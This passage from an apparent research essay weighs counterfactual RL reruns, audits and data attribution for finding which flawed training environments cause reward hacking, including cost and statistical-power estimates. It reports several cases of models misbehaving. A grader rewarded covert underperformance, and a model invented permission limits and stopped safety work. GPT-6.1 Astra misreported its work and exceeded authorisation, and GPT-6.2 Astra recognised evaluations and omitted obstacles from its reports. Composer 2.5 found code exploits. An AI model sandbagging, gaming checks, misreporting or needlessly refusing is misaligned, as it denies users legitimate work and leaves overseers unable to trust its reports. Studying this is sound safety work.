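- One of the graders used in reinforcement learning tended, in certain tests, to favor covert underperformance over both an open refusal and full help. That is the kind of flaw a patched run could test, but OpenAI could not establish that it caused the gap.
- A dataset used for supervised fine-tuning made the model more likely to invent permission limits and to stop work on grounds of safety. Further experiments did not show that it could explain the behavior by itself.

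OpenAI then tried a shortcut to removing the dataset. If $\theta$ stands for the finished model's parameters and $\Delta_d$ for the change in parameters associated with training on dataset $d$, the altered model is simply

$$\theta' = \theta - \Delta_d$$

Subtracting the change the dataset had made to the model raised performance on safety research and closed the gap, but this is not equivalent to never training on the dataset. Any later training acted on a model the dataset had already altered, and the subtraction leaves the effects of that training in place. The subtraction might also have closed the gap by weakening a general habit of caution that came from elsewhere. OpenAI still considers the exact cause unknown.

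Retraining could separate the effects of the grader and the dataset. It would need the four arms described earlier for gameable sequences, with the grader repaired or not and the dataset included or not. If the grader matters only in a model that has already learned to stop work on safety grounds, either repairing the grader or removing the dataset might close most of the gap.

In an earlier experiment, OpenAI took several checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of its o3 model and used synthetic document finetuning to teach them which coding styles different authorities preferred. Later checkpoints increasingly chose the grader's preferred style, even over those of users and developers, while their preference for other authorities changed comparatively little. That comparison served as a control, indicating that the model wasn't just becoming more obedient in general. But this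 experiment too couldn't identify the cause, because every checkpoint came from the same mix of environments.

Developers can also act before they know the cause. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding it less reliable at describing what it had done and more prone to go beyond what users had authorized. The company planned to investigate the cause afterward.

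### Hacking rates of current models

The newest models from both companies rarely hack, at least in tests. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published a reward hacking benchmark with 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model tested, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists far higher rates for other developers' models, such as 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

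Gray Swan argues that the target hack rate should be very close to 0%, because agents encounter opportunities to hack many times a day. If the benchmark rates held in ordinary work and an agent encountered 20 independent opportunities a day, a model with a 4.1% rate would hack at least once on about 57% of days, and a model with a 0.8% rate would on about 15%.

A low rate of reward hacking, or a drop from one model to the next, does not show which change caused it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both put a lot of work into catching reward hacking, which could explain their good scores, but so could better alignment training or more capable models that need shortcuts less often.

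Some of the improvement could also come from models recognizing the test. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did, and was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, its hacking rate in ordinary use could be well above 0.8%.

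## What such runs cost and why they are rare at full scale

A counterfactual run costs about as much as the run it repeats, and a developer with many suspect environments needs many of them. In the first LeetCode experiments of Wong and colleagues, each run took about 3 hours on four H200 chips, or 12 GPU-hours. Testing 100 environments one at a time takes one arm for each patched environment, plus an unpatched arm for comparison. With three seeds per arm, that makes

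$$(100 + 1) \times 3 = 303 \text{ runs}, \qquad 303 \times 12 = 3{,}636 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, the experiment would cost about 7,300 dollars, which a small research group could afford.

### The same experiment with larger runs

*More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) compares training methods for agents across 132 small reinforcement learning runs, which averaged about 92 GPU-hours each. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports about 288 GPU-hours for one run with an 8-billion-parameter agent. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports using 256 GPUs for about 16 hours, or roughly 4,100 GPU-hours, for a 32-billion-parameter coding agent.

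Longer training costs far more. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and spent 16,000 on each run that left out one component of their method. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that family of open models, describes continuing the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which comes to 112,896 GPU-hours. Repeating the sum for each of these gives:

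| Published run | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours for 303 runs |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode problems, 4 billion parameters | 12 | 3,636 |
| Various agents, average of 132 runs | 92 | 28,000 |
| Agent, 8 billion | 288 | 87,000 |
| Coding agent, 32 billion | 4,100 | 1.2 million |
| Math, 8 billion, one component left out | 16,000 | 4.8 million |
| Math, 8 billion, longest run | 100,000 | 30 million |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32 billion | 112,896 | 34 million |

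The rows are only roughly comparable because the chips differ. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra would be higher still, since The Decoder reports that its reasoning training took about 140,000 GPU-hours.

*Olmo 3* uses a price of $2 per GPU-hour, which makes the last row about $68 million. At the same price, the paper puts the whole development of the original 32-billion-parameter Think model, from the start of pretraining to evaluation, at $2.75 million. Testing 100 environments one at a time would therefore cost about 25 times as much as developing that model, and would occupy its 1,024-GPU cluster for almost four years.

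The leading companies' runs are probably larger. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that post-training the model took more compute than pretraining its base model.

These companies also have much larger budgets. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent around 5 billion dollars on research and development compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training of released models. If one production run of reinforcement learning cost 10 million dollars (an invented figure), the 303 runs would cost about 3 billion, or 60% of that budget. Testing a single environment, with three seeds in each of two arms, would cost 60 million, or a little over 1%. The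 cost therefore rules out testing every environment, but not a few of them.

Reusing the original run's records would save little time or energy, because a counterfactual run has to generate its own attempts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, found that generating attempts takes most of the time and energy in reinforcement learning.

### More responses or more runs

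Three seeds per arm may not be enough. Suppose the unpatched model misbehaves in 10% of test responses and the patched model in 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.95]}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

independent responses. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Collecting 430 responses is cheap, since the LeetCode runs generated 256 attempts at every training step.

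But responses from one model are not independent evidence about a patch, because they all depend on how that one run happened to go. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true misbehavior rate between seeds, $k$ the number of runs per arm and $m$ the number of responses per run. The variance of the measured difference is then roughly

$$\underbrace{\frac{2s^2}{k}}_{\text{luck of the runs}} + \underbrace{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{km}}_{\text{luck of the responses}}$$

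where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two arms' average rates. Sampling more responses per run shrinks only the second term. If $s$ is 5 percentage points (again invented), the smallest difference the experiment would detect 80% of the time is:

| Runs per arm | Responses per run | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 20 points |
| 1 | 43,000 | 20 points |
| 3 | 430 | 12 points |
| 16 | 27 | 7 points |
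| 16 | 430 | 5 points |

Sampling a hundred times as many responses from one run changes almost nothing, while spreading the original 430 over 16 runs helps a great deal. The table also makes small experiments look better than they are, because it treats $s$ as known. A researcher with three runs per arm has to estimate $s$ from those runs, and one with a single run can't estimate it.

The spread between seeds can be much larger than 5 points. In the multiplication experiment of Li and colleagues, the ten runs with a fully shared loophole had a standard deviation of about 16 points. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 160 runs per arm. That condition was unusually unstable, and the model was tiny. Khatri and colleagues repeated one 8-billion-parameter run three times and found that the projected final pass rate varied by only about 0.02. But ordinary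 measures of ability like this one are a misleading guide to variation in loophole use, because two runs can be equally good at math when only one of them has found a loophole.

When each run either turns to hacking or doesn't, the run is the natural unit to count. If patching the environments cuts the share of runs that hack from 100% to zero, four runs per arm are enough to show the effect. If it cuts the share from 50% to 25%, showing the effect takes about 55 runs per arm.

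Testing 100 environments at the 5% significance level would also make about five harmless ones appear to matter. Dividing the significance level by 100 fixes this but requires about 2.4 times as many runs. All 100 comparisons also share the unpatched arm, so one unlucky run there distorts every result. Giving that arm 30 seeds instead of 3 adds only 9% to the number of runs and cuts the variance due to seeds in each comparison by 45%.

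### When removing one environment shows nothing

Even with enough runs, a null result may only mean that other environments teach the same hack. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) mentions a similar weakness in research on pretraining data, where removing one example at a time is sensitive to the randomness of retraining and tends to miss the effects of groups of examples.

Khatri and colleagues found the same problem with training methods. Adding higher numerical precision to a basic method raised the projected pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing it from their finished method, which had other improvements, made little difference for a model of the same size. A researcher who ran only the second test might have concluded that the precision fix didn't help.

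Some evidence suggests that environments can substitute for one another in teaching skills. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents trained in a single environment usually improved in others too, though by less. Hacking habits may carry over in the same way, but this is an inference from results on ordinary skills.

One answer is to reverse the experiment by patching every known loophole and then reopening one. If hacking returns, that loophole is enough to cause it, even if others are too. This test misses loopholes that lead to hacking only in combination, and it takes the same 303 runs for 100 environments.

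In production training, the set of tasks may depend on the model, which complicates the comparison. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes selecting and creating harder tasks during the run as the model began to solve most of the existing ones. If a patch stops the model from passing some tasks by hacking, such a system might give it easier tasks for longer, and the two runs would then differ in their later tasks as well as in the loophole. A researcher could give the patched model the original run's sequence of tasks, but those tasks were chosen for a model that was passing more of them. Using the fixed sequence comes closer to measuring the effect of the loophole alone, while letting the tasks adapt shows what the developer would get from the patch.

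The patched arm will also contain loopholes that nobody has found. In one case, Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring tools during training. If the model in a patched arm switches to an exploit like this, the models in both arms will have learned to hack, and the comparison will understate how much harm hacking does. The experiment therefore has to include checking the patched run's transcripts for new exploits.

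### Testing groups instead of single environments

Patching environments in groups reduces both the number of runs and the problem of substitutes. If 100 environments fall into ten groups, each with a common grader or type of flaw, testing the groups takes $(10 + 1) \times 3 = 33$ runs. The experiment no longer shows which environment in a group caused the harm, but if they share a flaw, the developer will probably want to repair them all anyway.

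Group results may also be more repeatable. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models on web text mixed with four families of arithmetic data, and estimated how much each block of text affected what the models learned. The rankings of individual blocks barely correlated between runs (0.09 at most), while the patterns for whole families held up. They then deleted one family at a time. Without its worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after deleting the same amount of data at random. Random deletion would be a useful control for dropping environments too, because it separates the effect of losing these tasks from the effect of losing any tasks. (This was pretraining on fixed text, so it is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.)

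If only one environment causes the misbehavior, repeated halving finds it in fewer runs than patching each environment separately. The researcher patches half of the candidates. If misbehavior falls, the cause is in the patched half, and otherwise it is in the other half. Seven rounds are enough for 100 candidates, because $2^7 = 128$. With three seeds per round and one shared unpatched arm, this takes 24 runs instead of 303.

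The rounds have to happen one after another, though, so seven rounds at 21 days each, as in the Olmo continuation, would take about five months. Even if each round has a 90% chance of giving the right answer, the chance that all seven do is only 48%.

Halving can fail if two environments can each teach the hack on their own. About half the time, the first split separates them. Patching one half then leaves the environment in the other half active, so misbehavior doesn't fall and the researcher moves on to search that other half. The environment in the first half stays unpatched in every later round, so misbehavior never falls and the search ends at an arbitrary environment. Patching that environment alone would reveal the mistake, but only after seven rounds of wasted training. Starting with every environment patched and reopening half of them at a time avoids this failure, provided that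 one loophole is enough to bring the hacking back.

Dropping half of the environments would be worse than patching them, because the model would also lose a lot of useful training. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how an agent's loss, the negative logarithm of its success rate, depends on the number of different environments, $D$. For an 8-billion-parameter model on math and code, the part of the loss that depended on $D$ was proportional to $D^{-0.41}$, so halving $D$ multiplies that part by $2^{0.41}$, or about 1.33. A weaker model might also hack more often, which could hide the benefit of removing a loophole.

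A less familiar option is to change several groups in every run. With ten groups and 32 runs, a balanced plan patches each group in 16 runs and leaves it open in the rest, so every run provides evidence about all ten groups. Testing one group at a time with 16 seeds per arm would take 176 runs. But each estimate from the balanced plan averages over runs in which about half of the other groups are patched, so it may differ from the effect of patching that group in the real training mix.

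### Checkpoints, short runs and small models

Branching from a checkpoint avoids repeating the training that both arms share. If the branches begin 80% of the way through an Olmo-sized run, 303 of them take about 7 million GPU-hours, instead of 34 million for full runs. But the experiment then measures only the effect of a late repair. The branches also share any chance events from the original run up to that point. If the model happened to find a loophole that most runs miss, even hundreds of branches won't reveal this, so the researcher still needs checkpoints from several independent runs. Anthropic's three-day return to an earlier checkpoint shows that developers can branch a production run when they have reason to.

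Shorter runs use proportionally less compute, but hacking may not appear in time. It took between about 80 and 250 steps to appear in the LeetCode, late-repair and train-puzzle experiments, so a 50-step comparison would have missed it in all three. Khatri and colleagues could predict the pass rate at 16,000 GPU-hours from the first 8,000 because it rose along a smooth curve. Such extrapolation is unlikely to work for hacking, which can be almost absent for most of a run and then become dominant within a few dozen steps.

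Using small models saves the most compute. In *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix pretraining data, training 1,024 models with 100 million parameters each took about 1,800 GPU-hours, roughly as many as training one 4-billion-parameter model. But a run with a small model can only show the effect of a loophole the model finds. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5's workarounds grew more sophisticated as the model became more adept, and a 4-billion-parameter model would probably never try decompiling bytecode. A positive result in a small model is therefore a good reason to suspect an environment, but a larger model might still exploit an environment where the small one showed no effect.

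Static audits need no training. Zhang's audit sampled 16 programs per task, or 1,600 for 100 tasks, which is about 3% of what a single LeetCode run generated. Its scores predicted where false positives would earn reward (the 0.80 correlation), but Zhang describes the audit as locating exposure, not final damage. Counting accepted errors also doesn't show which repair matters most, as the 38-point difference between Li and colleagues' two patches shows.

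### Attribution without retraining

Data attribution tries to estimate the result of a rerun without doing one. This can work well for fixed datasets. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied the open model OLMo 2, which sometimes complied with harmful requests if they ended with a harmless formatting instruction. The model had learned this behavior from a dataset of 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

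For each pair, they calculated the direction in the model's internal activations that separates the preferred response from the rejected one. They then ranked the pairs by how closely this direction matched the one associated with the bad habit. Ranking the whole dataset took 12 GPU-hours and cost about $30. To check the ranking, they retrained the model after changing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs. Removing those pairs cut harmful responses by 63%, and swapping their preferred and rejected responses cut them by 78%. As with dropping and penalizing, training against the behavior reduced it more than removing the examples did.

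Reinforcement learning is harder, because removing data changes the data that comes later. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a method that follows a sample's influence through later updates and the attempts those updates lead to. They tested it on two simulated robots by removing groups of samples and rerunning training with fresh attempts. The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of only 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for an older method.

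The test covered only two rounds of training. Ignoring the effect on later attempts barely changed the correlations, which seems to conflict with Rege's proof that this effect can reverse the answer. This is probably because two rounds give the data little time to diverge. Liu and colleagues also used a simplified version of the method to filter training data, which improved training on standard control tasks and on a language-model task about reducing toxic text. So the scores can be useful for choosing data even though they poorly predict the result of a rerun.

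Attribution may be more reliable over short stretches of training. When Lee and colleagues applied it to a full pretraining run, its predictions were close to chance, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.22. Over four 100-step stretches from saved checkpoints of a larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. A developer could use attribution scores to choose which environments to test by branching, though nobody has shown that the scores are this accurate for hacking in reinforcement learning.

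Calculating the scores with a model that needs less compute also makes them less useful. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ranked fine-tuning examples by how much they contributed to emergent misalignment, and checked the rankings by retraining on filtered data. Filtering with another model's scores helped, but less than filtering with scores from the model being retrained.

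### Reruns or repairs

The argument for spending on audits and repairs instead is that a known loophole is worth closing whether or not it causes wider misbehavior, because it rewards work the developer doesn't want. If the developer would repair the environment whatever the result of a counterfactual run, the run can't change that decision, and the same compute could check thousands of other environments.

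Monitoring can also reveal a problem clearly enough that no rerun is needed. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits. The model had learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because the reward function didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward function, and the behavior stabilized.

Full reruns are easiest to justify when a repair is expensive or may not help. A stricter grader may reject correct work, and an environment with a loophole may also teach a valuable skill. A developer may also have to choose between repairing old environments and building new ones that teach good conduct, and audits alone can't show which would help more. Reruns are also the only way to test whether the cheaper methods work. The evidence for Xiao and Aranguri's ranking comes from retraining, and they studied only one behavior in depth because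 each check required a full retrain.

For an Olmo-sized run, testing one suspect environment with three seeds per arm would take about 677,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1.4 million. That is about half the cost of developing the original model, and substitution could still obscure the result. Auditing and repair therefore seem a better use of the money for most environments.

Full-scale training would be more informative if it compared the original environments with a version in which every known loophole is closed. With four seeds per arm, this would cost about $1.8 million at the same scale. The comparison couldn't identify which environment was responsible, but it would show how much of the final model's misbehavior the known loopholes cause together, because the model could no longer mask the effect by switching from one to another.

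The companies don't explain in their published accounts why they haven't reported such a comparison, so any motive is an inference. The more plausible explanation is that these experiments compete for chips and staff with work meant to produce a better model, and a team that has just repaired its environments has little practical reason to train another model on the broken ones. Cost alone is not a convincing explanation, because most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to things other than final training runs. Companies may also have run comparisons they chose not to publish.
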